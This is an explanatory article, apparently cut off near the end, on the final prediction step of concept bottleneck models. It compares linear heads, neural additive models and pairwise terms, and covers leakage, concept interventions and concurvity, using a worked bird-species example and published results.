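# Neural additive models and neural decision trees as interpretable last steps of concept-based models

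## How a concept model gets from concepts to an answer

Concept-based models are machine-learning models that reach an answer through properties a person can name and check. Given a photograph of a bird, such a model first scores concepts like "has a crest" or "has an eye ring", then predicts the species from those scores. A birdwatcher who doesn't understand the network's internal numbers can still see that the bird has no crest and dispute that score. The last step, from scores to species, determines whether she can also see how the crest score affected the answer. In most published models, this step is a weighted sum, which is easy to read but cannot express an effect that rises and then falls, or one that depends on two concepts in combination.

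Two designs from outside the concept literature could replace the linear layer. The neural additive model, which Agarwal and colleagues published in 2020, replaces each weight with a learned curve, called a shape function. The deep neural decision tree, which Yang and colleagues published in 2018, sorts each case by a series of questions about its inputs, as an ordinary decision tree does, but learns by gradient descent like a neural network. Both groups tested their models on columns of a data table, so evidence of how the models behave on concept scores that another network has predicted from an image has to come from later systems.

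### Encoder and head

The standard concept-based model is the concept bottleneck model, which computes y = f(g(x)). The concept encoder g, usually a large image network, turns the raw input x into a list of concept scores, and the head f turns that list into the answer y. The list is called a bottleneck because the head receives nothing else from the image. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the idea from older work on faces and animals and tested it on two tasks. The first was grading knee osteoarthritis from x-rays on a four-level scale, using ten graded clinical concepts such as joint space narrowing and bone spurs. The second was identifying bird species in CUB, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 species, using 112 yes/no attributes.

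They trained the two parts in three ways. Independent training fits the encoder to the concept labels and, separately, the head to the true concepts, so the head meets predicted concepts for the first time in use. Sequential training fits the encoder first and then fits the head to the encoder's predictions. Joint training fits both at once by minimising

task loss + λ × concept loss,

where the task loss measures errors in the answer, the concept loss measures errors in the concepts, and λ sets how much the concepts matter. Only in joint training does the answer influence the encoder. The gradient, which tells the training procedure how to change each number in the model to reduce the loss, then passes back through the head and into g.

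On the bird data, joint training gave a species error of 19.9 percent, compared with 24.0 percent for independent training and 24.3 percent for sequential training. An ordinary network without concept training had an error of 17.5 percent. On the knee data, all three versions of the bottleneck model matched or slightly beat the ordinary network.

Concept models also differ in what the encoder passes to the head. A hard concept is either 0 or 1, while a soft concept is a score or probability between 0 and 1, such as 0.6 for a doubtful crest. Hard concepts can still preserve this uncertainty. In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) draw 200 sets of zeros and ones from the encoder's probabilities, run the head on each set and average the results.

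The bottleneck also lets a person intervene by overwriting a predicted concept with the right value, after which the head recomputes the answer without retraining. When Koh and colleagues simulated this on the x-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts cut the root-mean-square error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a grade that runs from 0 to 3. On the birds, the sequential and joint models passed the head raw scores instead of probabilities between 0 and 1, so there was no obvious right value for a corrected concept. Koh and colleagues used the 5th percentile of a concept's training scores for "absent" and the 95th for "present". A joint model that passed on probabilities responded better to corrections, but its error without them rose from 19.9 to 22.4 percent. All the corrections came from the data set's labels rather than from a person, who might make mistakes, and Koh and colleagues call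 the bird results optimistic partly for that reason.

### Leakage

Leakage is information about the answer that concept scores carry beyond what the named concepts mean. Havasi and colleagues illustrate it with a classifier for cats and dogs that uses the concepts "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so knowing whether an animal has them doesn't help classify it. But suppose the encoder scores fur slightly above tail for cats and tail slightly above fur for dogs. The head can then classify the picture correctly just by comparing the two scores, even though the presence of fur and a tail doesn't explain the answer.

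*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) formally defines a concept as leaking about the task when its predicted score shares more information with the answer than its true value does. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) averages this excess over concepts to compare models.

Joint training encourages leakage, because the gradient updates push the encoder to pass along any information that helps the head predict the answer. But leakage can also occur without joint training. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, took a set of handwritten digits with no 4s or 5s, trained an encoder to score "is a 4" and "is a 5", froze the encoder, and trained a head to tell odd digits from even ones. The true value of both concepts was 0 for every picture, so the head should have done no better than chance,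 but it reached 69 percent accuracy. The encoder's probability for "is a 4" depends on how far a picture lies from its boundary between 4s and everything else, and that distance varies with the shape of the digit.

Leakage can make the predicted concepts inaccurate even when the final answer is usually right. In Havasi and colleagues' repeat of the bird experiment, a joint model with λ = 0.01 named the right species in 82.1 percent of photographs but got all 112 concepts right in only 0.1 percent. With hard concepts, the figures were 79.5 and 68.0 percent. An average over concepts can hide this problem. Koh and colleagues had reported a mean concept error of 3.1 percent for their joint bird model, slightly better than for the other two kinds of training. Interventions can reveal the problem, because replacing a leaky score with the true value also removes the extra information about the species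 that the score carried. In Havasi and colleagues' test, the joint models got worse after corrections that should have helped them.

Espinosa Zarlenga thinks the field judges leakage too harshly. Real concept lists have gaps, and a model that cannot leak has no way to make up for them. For example, a list without "scales" is a poor basis for recognising reptiles. On this view, some leakage is benign, provided that training also penalises wrong answers when every concept has its true value, so that interventions keep working. This is a fair defence of such a model's accuracy, but it is less help to someone trying to interpret the head. A weight on "fur" (or a curve, or a branch of a tree) shows how the model uses fur only as far as the score measures fur.

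Leakage also makes it harder to compare heads. Havasi and colleagues point out that a flexible head, such as a deep network, quickly learns to decode leaked information. If a curve or a tree beats a weighted sum on soft concepts, accuracy alone cannot show whether the gain comes from modeling a concept's nonlinear effect or from making better use of the leak.

### The linear head

For each possible answer, the linear head computes a score

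s = b + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ,

where c₁ to cₖ are the concept scores, w₁ to wₖ are learned weights and b is a constant. The answer with the highest score wins. The product w₁c₁ is what the first concept contributed to this one prediction. If "crest" has a weight of 2 for some species, a definite crest adds 2 to that species' score, a half-certain crest adds 1, and an absent one adds nothing, whatever the other concepts may be. So a person can read the head at two levels. The weights for a species, sorted by size, describe what the model looks for in general; the products for a photograph account for that photograph.

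Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) did this on a large scale in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*. They took their concepts from the language model GPT-3 and trained with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, leaving 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class. For one photograph of a red-headed woodpecker, "a red head" made the largest contribution, and the absence of "a rosy breast" also counted in favour. An absent concept can contribute because the concept scores average zero. The weights for whole classes also make sense. In their model for ImageNet, a collection of photographs of everyday things in 1,000 classes, "citrus fruit" contributes to both "orange" and "lemon", and the colour concepts distinguish the two.

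They then looked for mistakes where the concepts seemed right but the weights seemed wrong, and changed ten weights by hand. This corrected 38 predictions on the validation images and made 17 correct ones wrong. The gain is tiny, but it is hard to see how anyone would make such a repair in a network whose weights aren't tied to named concepts. The model's head has about 4.5 million weights, of which 34,550 are nonzero. A person can read the nonzero weights for one class, but there are too many to read for every class.

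Most concept-based models compute the answer as a weighted sum of the concepts. Barbiero (2026), in *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures*, says that most interpretability work uses a simple linear model for this step, and names neural additive models among the few exceptions, along with concept embedding predictors and mixtures of linear models. This is only an informed remark, since the paper proposes a way of drawing architectures and contains no experiments or counts, but a survey supports it. Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *What’s in the Bottle?*, tabulate 108 works on concept bottleneck models. Seventy use only a linear head, 16 use a multi-layer network, and one uses both. The remaining 21 use graph networks, symbolic rules, language models or methods the survey labels "miscellaneous". It has no category for additive models or trees. The count is rough, since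 it lists Koh and colleagues as "linear" although only their bird model was. Some authors treat linearity as part of the definition of a concept bottleneck model rather than as a choice, and *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) is one example.

The usual alternative is an opaque network. Havasi and colleagues used a two-layer network with 200 hidden units on top of their hard bird concepts, and Koh and colleagues used a three-layer network on top of the knee concepts. These heads can express far more than a weighted sum, but each hidden unit mixes many concepts, so its weights are hard to interpret.

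There is some evidence that a linear head is a disadvantage on real concepts. When Koh and colleagues replaced the knee model's three-layer head with a linear one, accuracy before intervention hardly changed, but correcting the concepts then helped less. They found this surprising and did not explain it. The linear head also did worse under independent training, where the head learns from true concepts. This suggests, on one data set, that the problem is the limited range of functions a linear head can represent, rather than the switch from predicted to true concepts, which can make a head trained only on predictions less accurate.

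### Two rules about a bird

A made-up example shows the limits exactly. A model uses three concepts to decide whether a bird belongs to a certain species. Crest and eye ring are each 0 or 1, and bill length runs from 0 for the shortest bill to 1 for the longest. The head answers yes when its score is above zero. The example compares two possible rules for the species.

- Rule A: the species has a medium bill, from 0.4 to 0.6.
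- Rule B: the species has exactly one of crest and eye ring.

The linear head is s = b + w₁ × crest + w₂ × eye ring + w₃ × bill length. With crest and eye ring fixed, the score changes with bill length at the constant rate w₃. If w₃ is positive, a bill of 0.8 scores higher than a bill of 0.5, so a head that accepts the medium bill also accepts the long one. If w₃ is negative, a head that accepts the medium bill also accepts a short bill of 0.2. If w₃ is zero, bill length makes no difference. A linear head therefore can't represent rule A, which requires the score to rise and then fall as the bill gets longer.

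The head cannot represent rule B for another reason. A bird with neither feature must score zero or less, and a bird with only a crest must score above zero, so w₁ is positive. A bird with only an eye ring must also score above zero, so w₂ is positive too. A bird with both features then scores higher than a bird with only one, so the head outputs yes when the correct answer under rule B is no. Rule B requires an interaction, which is an effect of two concepts together that is not the sum of their separate effects.

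The yes-or-no form matters because a head that picks the highest of several scores can represent rule A if other species have the short and long bills. For example, the short-billed species could score 0.4 − bill length, the medium-billed species a constant 0, and the long-billed species bill length − 0.6. Each score is linear in bill length, and the medium-billed species has the highest score exactly when bill length is between 0.4 and 0.6.

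On CUB, a linear head can identify every species from error-free concepts, unless two species share the same pattern of concepts. The attribute labels are noisy, so Koh and colleagues set them by majority vote within each species. For example, if most crows in the data are labelled as having black wings, all crows are given that label. Each species therefore has one fixed pattern of zeros and ones. For each species, a linear head can count how many of the 112 concepts match the pattern by using a weight of +1 for each concept the species has and −1 for each it lacks, plus a constant. A tie with a linear head on these labels therefore does not show that a curve or tree is useless. If the curve or tree does better, the reason may be that it handles the encoder's errors better, or it may be leakage.

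Three tests apply to any head that might replace the weighted sum:

1. What can it express? Rule A stands for effects that are not straight lines, rule B for interactions.
2. Do useful gradients reach the concept encoder? A hard cut such as "bill longer than 0.4" is flat on both sides, so its gradient is zero and the encoder learns nothing through it. Independent and sequential training can live with that. Joint training cannot, although the gradient it depends on is also what encourages leakage.
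3. How much must a person read, to follow one prediction and to follow the whole model?

The linear head cannot express either rule. It passes gradients back well, because a small change in a concept changes the score in proportion to the concept's weight. Every concept with a nonzero weight therefore gets a signal, which has the same strength at every concept value. In the bird model, explaining one species' score takes up to 112 products of a weight and a concept, and the whole head has 22,400 weights before any pruning. Havasi and colleagues' two-layer network can express both rules and also passes gradients back. It has 62,400 weights, excluding constants, and reading them all would not show a person how a crest affects a species' score.

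## The neural additive model and what it can say about concepts

A generalized additive model drops the linear head's straight lines but still adds up one contribution per input. Hastie and Tibshirani (1986), in *Generalized Additive Models*, introduced it as an extension of ordinary regression. They replaced each product of a weight and an input with a smooth function of that input, and estimated the function from the data instead of choosing its form in advance. The model is

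g(E[y]) = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_K(x_K),

where E[y] is the expected answer, β is a constant, and f₁ to f_K are the shape functions. The link function g adapts the sum to the type of answer. For a house price, g leaves the sum alone. For a yes-or-no answer, the sum stands for the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), so a sum of 0 means a probability p of 0.5 and a sum of 2 means about 0.88. If every shape function is a straight line, the model is linear or logistic regression again.

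A person can read the model by plotting each shape function against its input. The effect of one input on the sum never depends on the others, so K plots and a constant describe the whole computation exactly. To follow a single prediction, they find the height of each curve at that case's input value and add these heights to the constant.

Statisticians first fitted the curves with splines, which join low-order polynomials smoothly and tend to round off sudden jumps. Later methods used boosted trees, a long series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The usual example is the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), whose curves can jump but consist of flat steps, so no useful gradient passes through them to a concept encoder.

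### One small network per input

*Neural Additive Models* (Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues, 2020) makes each shape function a neural network with one input and one output. The model adds the networks' outputs to a constant and applies the link function, and backpropagation trains all the networks together. A version from 1999, the generalized additive neural network, typically used one to five hidden units per input and needed a person to inspect plots and decide when to add more units.

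The first difficulty was that ordinary networks did not learn jagged curves. Real data often contain jumps, for instance where doctors start a treatment once a blood value passes a threshold. To test this, Agarwal and colleagues made up data with 100 evenly spaced inputs between −1 and 1. They gave each input a random probability between 0.1 and 0.9 and drew 100 yes-or-no labels from it, so the right curve jumps at almost every input. A network with 1,024 ReLU units (which output zero for negative values and pass positive values on unchanged) still learned a fairly smooth curve after 10,000 passes through the data, and so did a network with three hidden layers. Both were large enough to represent the jumps, and the problem disappeared when each update used all the data instead of a small batch, so the training caused it. Agarwal and colleagues suspect a known bias of ReLU networks towards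 smooth functions.

Their remedy is the exp-centred unit, or ExU, which computes

h(x) = f(e^w × (x − b)).

Here b is the point where the unit switches on, w is the learned weight, and f is a ReLU with a ceiling. Because the slope is e^w rather than w, a small change in the weight changes the slope a lot. Raising w from 3 to 4 raises the slope from about 20 to about 55. With a ceiling of 1, a unit with w = 4 climbs from 0 to 1 within 0.018 of b and is flat on both sides. Each unit therefore adds a small, steep step at one place without changing the curve's shape elsewhere. The starting weights have to be large, between about 3 and 4, so that training begins from a jagged random curve. ExUs make jumpy functions easier to learn, but they don't enlarge the set of functions a network can represent.

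There is little evidence that ExUs help on real data. Agarwal and colleagues list their chosen settings for five real data sets. They used ExUs on two and ordinary ReLU networks, with hidden layers of 64, 64 and 32 units, on the other three. In predicting deaths in intensive care, one of the two ExU cases, both kinds of unit scored about 0.829, although the ExU curves were jumpier. ExUs helped only on credit-card fraud, where they scored 0.980 against about 0.974 for ReLU units.

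A network that can fit any jump can also fit noise, so training includes four restraints:

- Dropout switches off random hidden units during training, which averages away many spurious jumps.
- Weight decay penalises large weights.
- An output penalty on the squared height of each curve keeps a curve near zero unless the data support it.
- Feature dropout switches off whole input networks at random, so that when inputs are correlated the model spreads the contribution among them. (Without this, an additive model can shift an effect from one curve to another, which makes the curves unstable.)

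The amount of regularization the model needed varied widely across tasks. The fraud model dropped 80 percent of its hidden units, while the models for house prices and credit scores used no dropout of either kind.

Agarwal and colleagues also averaged 20 copies of the model, each trained on a different split of the training data. In their plots, each copy's curve is a thin transparent line, and the background is darker where there are more cases. Readers can see that the curve is based on little evidence where the lines spread apart over a pale background, which they usually can't see from a table of weights.

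Adding 5 to one curve and subtracting 5 from another leaves every prediction unchanged, so the raw height of a curve is arbitrary. Agarwal and colleagues therefore subtract each curve's average over the training set and add it to the constant. A height above zero then means that the input value raises the sum relative to the curve's average contribution, and deleting a curve doesn't change the average sum over the training set.

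To predict several outputs, the design gives each input several small networks, and each output uses its own weighted sum of them. Every output gets its own curve for every input, but the outputs share training data. Agarwal and colleagues tested this on six artificial tasks that depended identically on two variables and differently on a third. With 2,500 training examples, the shared model had an average squared error of 0.712, compared with 1.083 for six separate models, and it did better in 119 of 120 runs. Because the tasks were built to share structure, the test shows that the mechanism works, but not how often real tasks are this similar.

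### Results on tables of ordinary features

The experiments of 2020 and 2021 used data tables whose columns people had already named and measured. Two of the tasks were to predict death in intensive care from the hospital records in MIMIC-II and to find 492 frauds among 284,807 card transactions. The other two were to predict the median house price in a Californian district and an applicant's FICO credit score. For the first two tasks, which have yes-or-no answers, the score is the AUC, which measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones (higher is better). For the other two, which have numerical answers, it is the root-mean-square error, or RMSE (lower is better). All figures are averages over five held-out parts of the data.

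| Model | Intensive care (AUC) | Card fraud (AUC) | House prices (RMSE) | Credit scores (RMSE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | 0.791 | 0.975 | 0.728 | 4.344 |
| Single decision tree | 0.768 | 0.956 | 0.720 | 4.900 |
| Neural additive model | 0.830 | 0.980 | 0.562 | 3.490 |
| EBM | 0.835 | 0.976 | 0.557 | 3.512 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees, unrestricted) | 0.844 | 0.981 | 0.532 | 3.345 |
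| Deep neural network | 0.832 | 0.978 | 0.492 | 3.324 |

The neural additive model was as accurate as the EBM to within the variation between folds, so the reason to prefer it over boosted trees has to be its gradients. It clearly beat the linear model everywhere except on card fraud, where all the models were close. It closed about 70 percent of the gap between the linear model and the deep network on house prices, and about 84 percent on credit scores. Most of the deep network's gain on these datasets therefore did not require interactions between features.

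The remaining gap on house prices probably comes from geography. The model has separate curves for latitude and longitude. The longitude curve jumps near San Francisco and Los Angeles, but this raises predicted prices at every latitude, not just near those cities. *Structural Neural Additive Models* (2023) reports a substantial gain on the same data from a model that handles the two coordinates jointly, and attributes the gain to that change.

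Several of the intensive-care curves have the shape of rule A, with a favourable middle range. Risk is lowest at a heart rate of 60 to 80 and at a systolic blood pressure near 120, and it rises on both sides. The plot for the PF ratio, a measure of lung function, dips suddenly at exactly 332. Agarwal and colleagues traced the dip to missing data. Most patients had never had the measurement, someone had filled the gaps with the average value of 332, and doctors tend to skip the test for patients whose lungs seem fine. They also checked the curves with a doctor and found most, but not all, consistent with medical knowledge. A drop in risk near a bilirubin value of 35, for example, remained unexplained. They warn that the curves describe the model's predictions, not what would happen if a doctor changed a patient's blood pressure.

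Their next example was COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. They trained on records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and the curve for race gave Black defendants a higher predicted risk than white or Asian ones. Because the curves are centred, setting that one to zero removes its contribution without changing the average sum. Agarwal and colleagues advise keeping the race column during training, since without it the bias can spread to correlated columns, where it is harder to find. That argument assumes the race curve has absorbed the whole effect, but correlated inputs can prevent this even when race is included. They write that the model is as accurate as black-box models on this data, but their table of scores has no COMPAS column.

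They then treated men and women as two outputs. The AUC rose from 0.737 to 0.739 overall and from 0.716 to 0.723 for women, differences well within the variation between folds. The curves changed more, with the severity of the charge mattering almost twice as much for women and the pattern across races differing between the sexes. Separate curves for men and women let sex interact with every other input, which a single additive model with sex as one of its inputs could not represent.

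In a third example, Agarwal and colleagues used data on more than 3,000 COVID-19 patients. The additive model turned each patient's measurements into the parameters of a second model, which predicted the risk of death under each treatment. The estimated benefit of a treatment was therefore a sum of curves. The benefit of anticoagulants and of anti-inflammatory painkillers fell as a blood marker of inflammation rose, while that of glucocorticoids rose slightly. The paper reports the curves but no accuracy score. This example is the paper's main demonstration that gradients matter, since boosted trees could not have been trained through a second model. But none of these experiments passed gradients through the additive model to a concept encoder. Agarwal and colleagues mention features learned from images only as future work.

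Later comparisons have not changed the general picture. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviewed 143 papers covering 430 data sets to compare additive models of all kinds with neural networks, and found that neither consistently performed better. The networks tended to do better with more data and more columns, though that advantage shrank over the years.

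### The same model as a head

Barbiero describes the neural additive model as a head with a separate small network for every concept k and output r, summed for each output:

y_r = b_r + Σ_k f_kr(c_k).

With 112 bird concepts and 200 species, this head has 22,400 curves, one for each weight in the linear head. A curve from a ReLU network of the size above has 6,240 weights, so the full head would have about 140 million. Readers can look at the plots instead of these weights. Sharing a few networks among the species, as in the multitask design, or sharing basis functions among the concepts makes the head much smaller but doesn't reduce the number of plots to read.

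With a task loss L, the gradient that joint training passes back to concept k is

∂L/∂c_k = Σ_r (∂L/∂y_r) × f′_kr(c_k).

The first factor measures how much the loss would change if the score of class r changed. The second is the slope of the curve at the concept's current score. In a linear head that slope is always the weight w_kr, but in an additive head it depends on the concept score and is zero wherever the curve is flat. If all of a concept's curves are flat at its current score, only the concept loss can correct that score.

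Rule A for the made-up bird species accepts bills between 0.4 and 0.6. A single curve can express this rule by taking the value +2 in that range and −2 outside it, with the other curves and the constant at zero. A bill of 0.5 scores +2, so the head outputs yes, while bills of 0.2 and 0.8 score −2, so it outputs no. But this curve is flat everywhere except at its two edges. If the encoder scores a medium bill as 0.2, the head gives the wrong answer, and the gradient through the bill curve is zero, so the error does not correct the score. If the edges are steep ramps 0.018 wide, like those of the ExU above, the slope there is about 220. The few birds near an edge then get a very large correction, and the others get none.

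A tent-shaped curve, 2 − 20 × |bill length − 0.5|, gives the same answers except exactly at 0.4 and 0.6. Its slope is 20 below the peak and −20 above it, so training pushes a misjudged bill length of 0.2 towards the middle. Both curves are about equally easy to read. Joint training needs a head that is differentiable and a curve that slopes where the encoder makes its mistakes, so units designed to produce sharp jumps look like a poor choice.

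Rule B, which accepts birds with exactly one of crest and eye ring, is out of reach for any choice of curves. Keep bill length fixed and write the score as F(crest, eye ring) = a + f₁(crest) + f₂(eye ring). Adding the scores for a bird with neither feature and a bird with both gives

F(0,0) + F(1,1) = 2a + f₁(0) + f₁(1) + f₂(0) + f₂(1) = F(0,1) + F(1,0).

Rule B needs both scores on the left to be zero or less and both scores on the right to be above zero. The two sums would then differ, but in an additive model they are always equal. The link function can't help, because it preserves the order of the scores, and neither can a larger network for each concept. Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026) point out in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures* that neural additive models are more expressive than older additive models but still cannot represent interactions between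 features.

As with rule A and the linear head, the additive model can avoid this limit when it chooses among several classes. Suppose a second species has neither feature and a third has both. If the scores are 0 for the first species, 0.5 − crest − eye ring for the second and crest + eye ring − 1.5 for the third, the highest score is always that of the right species. The additive model cannot represent rule B when a single score has to separate the species from everything else. A decision tree can make that separation by testing for the eye ring separately in birds with and without a crest.

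### Yes-or-no concepts leave only a straight line

The additive head has a more serious limit, which follows from the fact that many concept sets consist of yes-or-no properties. Only two points on a hard concept's curve ever matter, those at 0 and 1, and a straight line passes through any two points:

f(c) = f(0) + [f(1) − f(0)] × c.

The right-hand side equals f(0) at c = 0 and f(1) at c = 1. Substituting it into the head for every concept replaces each curve with a weight of f_kr(1) − f_kr(0) and adds the f_kr(0) terms to the constant. An additive head over hard concepts is therefore exactly a linear head, however many hidden units its networks have. This also holds for the method that draws zeros and ones from the encoder's probabilities, because the head is linear on every draw. Any difference in accuracy between the two heads on such inputs comes from training, for example from different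 regularization.

The curve can express more than a linear weight only when a concept has more than two values. A concept graded from 0 to 3, like many clinical findings, has four points on its curve, and a straight line generally cannot pass through all of them. But a linear head would do just as well if it received three yes-or-no concepts ("at least 1", "at least 2" and "at least 3") in place of the grade. A continuous measurement such as bill length has an unlimited number of possible points, so its curve can take shapes that no short list of weights can reproduce.

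The knee x-ray data that Koh and colleagues used has graded concepts, so an additive head could differ from a linear one there. Testing an additive head would also help explain why their linear head benefited less from corrected concepts than a three-layer network did. If the additive head restored the benefit, the linear head was missing nonlinear effects of individual concepts. Otherwise, interactions between concepts would be the likelier cause.

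If yes-or-no concepts have soft scores, the curve can bend between 0 and 1, for example at a crest score of 0.6, but it isn't obvious what a bend would mean. Under independent training on the bird data, an additive head would be trained only on crest scores of 0 and 1. If the encoder then passed it a probability of 0.6, the head would use a part of the curve that was not fitted to any training example.

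When the head trains on soft scores instead, the data support the bend in the curve, but the bend may reflect something other than crests. Suppose the score reveals nothing about the species beyond whether the bird has a crest, and higher scores go with a larger share of crested birds. The chance of the species at a given score is then a weighted average of two fixed chances, one for crested birds and one for uncrested ones. As the score rises, the weight shifts towards the crested birds, so the chance can only rise or only fall. A link function may bend the curve, but it can't make it change direction. If a model with this single concept has a curve for "has a crest" that peaks at 0.7 and then drops, either higher scores don't always go with a larger share of crested birds, or the scores leak other information about the species. With many correlated concepts, the cause is harder to identify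 because part of the bend may come from another concept. For bill length, the same peak could simply mean that the species is most likely at an intermediate length.

An additive head can also use more of the information leaked through a crest score than a linear head can. A linear head's output changes only in proportion to the score, while a curve with several narrow peaks can raise the output at 0.71 and lower it at 0.73.

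### Pairwise terms

The usual repair for missing interactions is to add functions of two inputs. Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013), in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, proposed models of the form

g(E[y]) = Σ f_i(x_i) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j),

with only a small number of pairs in the second sum. A person can still read a two-input function as a heat map, with one input along each side and colour for the height. Not every formula that mixes two inputs needs one. In their example, log(x₁²x₃) + x₂x₃, the logarithm splits into 2 log x₁ + log x₃ for positive inputs, which is additive, so the only interacting pair is x₂ and x₃.

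For two hard concepts, the heat map shrinks to a table with four cells. Three of the four degrees of freedom already exist in the constant and the two single-concept terms, so the pair adds one number, the weight on the product of the two concepts. That is enough for rule B. The score

−1 + 2 × crest + 2 × eye ring − 4 × crest × eye ring

is −1 for a bird with neither feature, +1 for a bird with exactly one, and −1 for a bird with both. A pairwise additive head over yes-or-no concepts is thus a linear head with some extra columns of products. It still has a ceiling. A rule that accepts birds with an odd number of three features is beyond any sum of one- and two-concept terms, for the same kind of reason that rule B is beyond a sum of single ones.

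How much pairs help depends heavily on the data. In *BAM*, Koike (2026) ran the EBM with and without pairs on six tables. Adding pairs reduced the error from 99.8 to 49.4 on hourly bicycle rentals and from 0.550 to 0.462 on Californian house prices. On the three yes-or-no problems, it raised the AUC by 0.008 or less. Lou and colleagues had found that a few pairs often brought an additive model close to the best unrestricted models. Both studies used tables of ordinary features, so they don't show whether concepts that people choose because each is informative by itself would interact more or less than hours and weekdays do.

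The difficulty is the number of candidate pairs. K concepts form K(K − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for the ten knee concepts and 6,216 for the 112 bird concepts. Modeling each bird pair with a separate function for each of 200 species would require more than 1.2 million small tables. Kishimoto, Yamanishi and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions*, found that neural additive models with every pair could not handle more than about 100 features, even on a graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. The 112 bird concepts exceed that limit, though it depends on the settings used.

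So the pairs have to be chosen. Lou and colleagues first fit the single-input curves. Then, for each pair of inputs, they cut each input's range in two, which divides the cases into four groups, and predict the average remaining error in each group. They rank the pairs by how much the best cuts reduce the error. A hard concept can be cut in only one place, so for two hard concepts this quick test is already the full pairwise model. When inputs are correlated, the test can pick out the wrong pair. If x₁ closely tracks x₃, an interaction between x₂ and x₃ can look like one between x₂ and x₁.

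Kishimoto and colleagues select features during training instead. Their model has a fixed number of one- and two-input networks, and each input slot starts as a weighted mixture of all the features. Gradually lowering a temperature setting concentrates the weights until one feature remains in each slot. With 50 slots for pairs, the user has 50 heat maps to read, regardless of the number of features. Because the selection works by gradient descent, it could run inside a jointly trained concept model. Early in training, though, the encoder would be adapting to a head whose inputs are still unnamed blends of concepts.

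Even a short list of heat maps may be unreadable. Koike argues that the pairwise functions in EBMs and similar models have such irregular contours that a practitioner cannot check them against what she knows. *BAM* instead restricts each function to a single hill or valley over two inputs, with its own centre, height, widths and tilt. A three-term model of survival on the Titanic has one hill over women in first class and a valley over older passengers in third class. With 15 such terms, the model's error on bicycle rentals was 66.0, between the EBM's errors without and with pairs, but its error on house prices was 0.589, worse than that of the EBM without pairs. Koike's evidence for readability is the plots, which were not tested on readers. The objection to irregular contours is also much weaker for hard concepts, because a function of two hard concepts is a table with four cells and has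 no contours.

*Neural Additive Experts* (2026) uses context instead of an explicit list of pairs. Each feature has several small predictors, and a gate combines them differently depending on the context. An eye ring could then count for a species when the crest is absent and against it when the crest is present. The contributions still add up, but a single curve no longer describes a concept's effect. To know what an eye ring contributed to one bird's score, a reader also has to know how the gate responded to that bird's other concepts.

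## When the curves of an additive model mislead

A plain additive model, without pairs or gates, has an advantage over most ways of explaining a neural network because its plots show exactly what the model computes. Methods such as LIME and SHAP only approximate an opaque network, and the approximation can be wrong. Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023) write in *Curve Your Enthusiasm* that the curves "precisely describe" what each input contributes, so that practitioners can fully understand the rule the model has learned.

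This is true of the arithmetic, but a person who looks at the curve for "yellow breast" usually also takes it to show how much a yellow breast matters for the species, and expects a second training run on the same data to produce much the same curve. Siems and colleagues spend most of their paper explaining why both assumptions can be wrong.

### Two concepts that nearly always occur together

Suppose that in 1,000 photographs, 480 birds have both a yellow breast and a yellow belly, 500 have neither, 10 have only the breast and 10 only the belly. Four heads predict whether a bird belongs to a certain species. Each adds the contributions of the two concepts to a constant of −1 and predicts the species when the score is above zero.

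| Head | Yellow breast adds | Yellow belly adds | Score with both | Score with neither | Score with breast only | Score with belly only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 2 | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| C | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| D | 5 | −2 | 2 | −1 | 4 | −3 |

The four heads give identical scores to 980 of the 1,000 birds, but their plots describe the species in four different ways. In head D's plot, a yellow belly counts against the species, although 480 of the 490 birds with a yellow belly get a yes. The other 20 birds, the starting weights and the regularization determine which head training produces.

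The difference matters when someone corrects a concept. Suppose the encoder has scored both concepts as present, and a birdwatcher changes the belly to white. Head A keeps its score of 2, head B drops to −1 and changes its answer, head C drops to 0.5, and head D rises to 4. Correcting one of two linked concepts creates a combination that is rare in the training data, so interventions expose an ambiguity that does little harm to ordinary predictions. Koh and colleagues' bird data can make this worse, because their majority vote lets two attributes differ only where a whole species has one without the other.

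The general name for this problem is concurvity, a term that statisticians have used since 1989. It occurs when there are functions, not all of them flat, for which

c₀ + g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + g_K(x_K) = 0

in every case in the data. Adding this sum to a fitted model changes the curves but none of the predictions on those data. If the functions are straight lines, this is collinearity, the familiar problem of correlated inputs in linear regression. In the bird example, breast minus belly is zero for 980 birds, so the concurvity is approximate.

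Curves can also create the problem even when the inputs are uncorrelated. Siems and colleagues draw x₁ from a normal distribution centered on zero and set x₂ = |x₁|. The correlation between them is zero, so a check for collinearity finds nothing, but the curve f₁(x₁) = |x₁| turns x₁ into a copy of x₂. A concept list with both "bill length" and "bill of unusual length" could cause the same problem.

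Over yes-or-no concepts, each curve is a straight line, so concurvity reduces to collinearity, which affects a linear head just as much. Soft scores allow curves with other shapes, which can mislead in more ways. If the breast and belly scores are equal in every photograph, a model can add a bump of height 2 around a score of 0.5 to one curve and subtract it from the other without changing any prediction. The first curve may then rise and fall in a way that reflects neither a real effect of the concept nor leakage.

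### A penalty on correlated curves

Siems and colleagues propose to discourage concurvity during training. For K inputs, they minimise

prediction loss + λ × R, where R = [2 / (K(K − 1))] × Σ_{i<j} |Corr(f_i(x_i), f_j(x_j))|.

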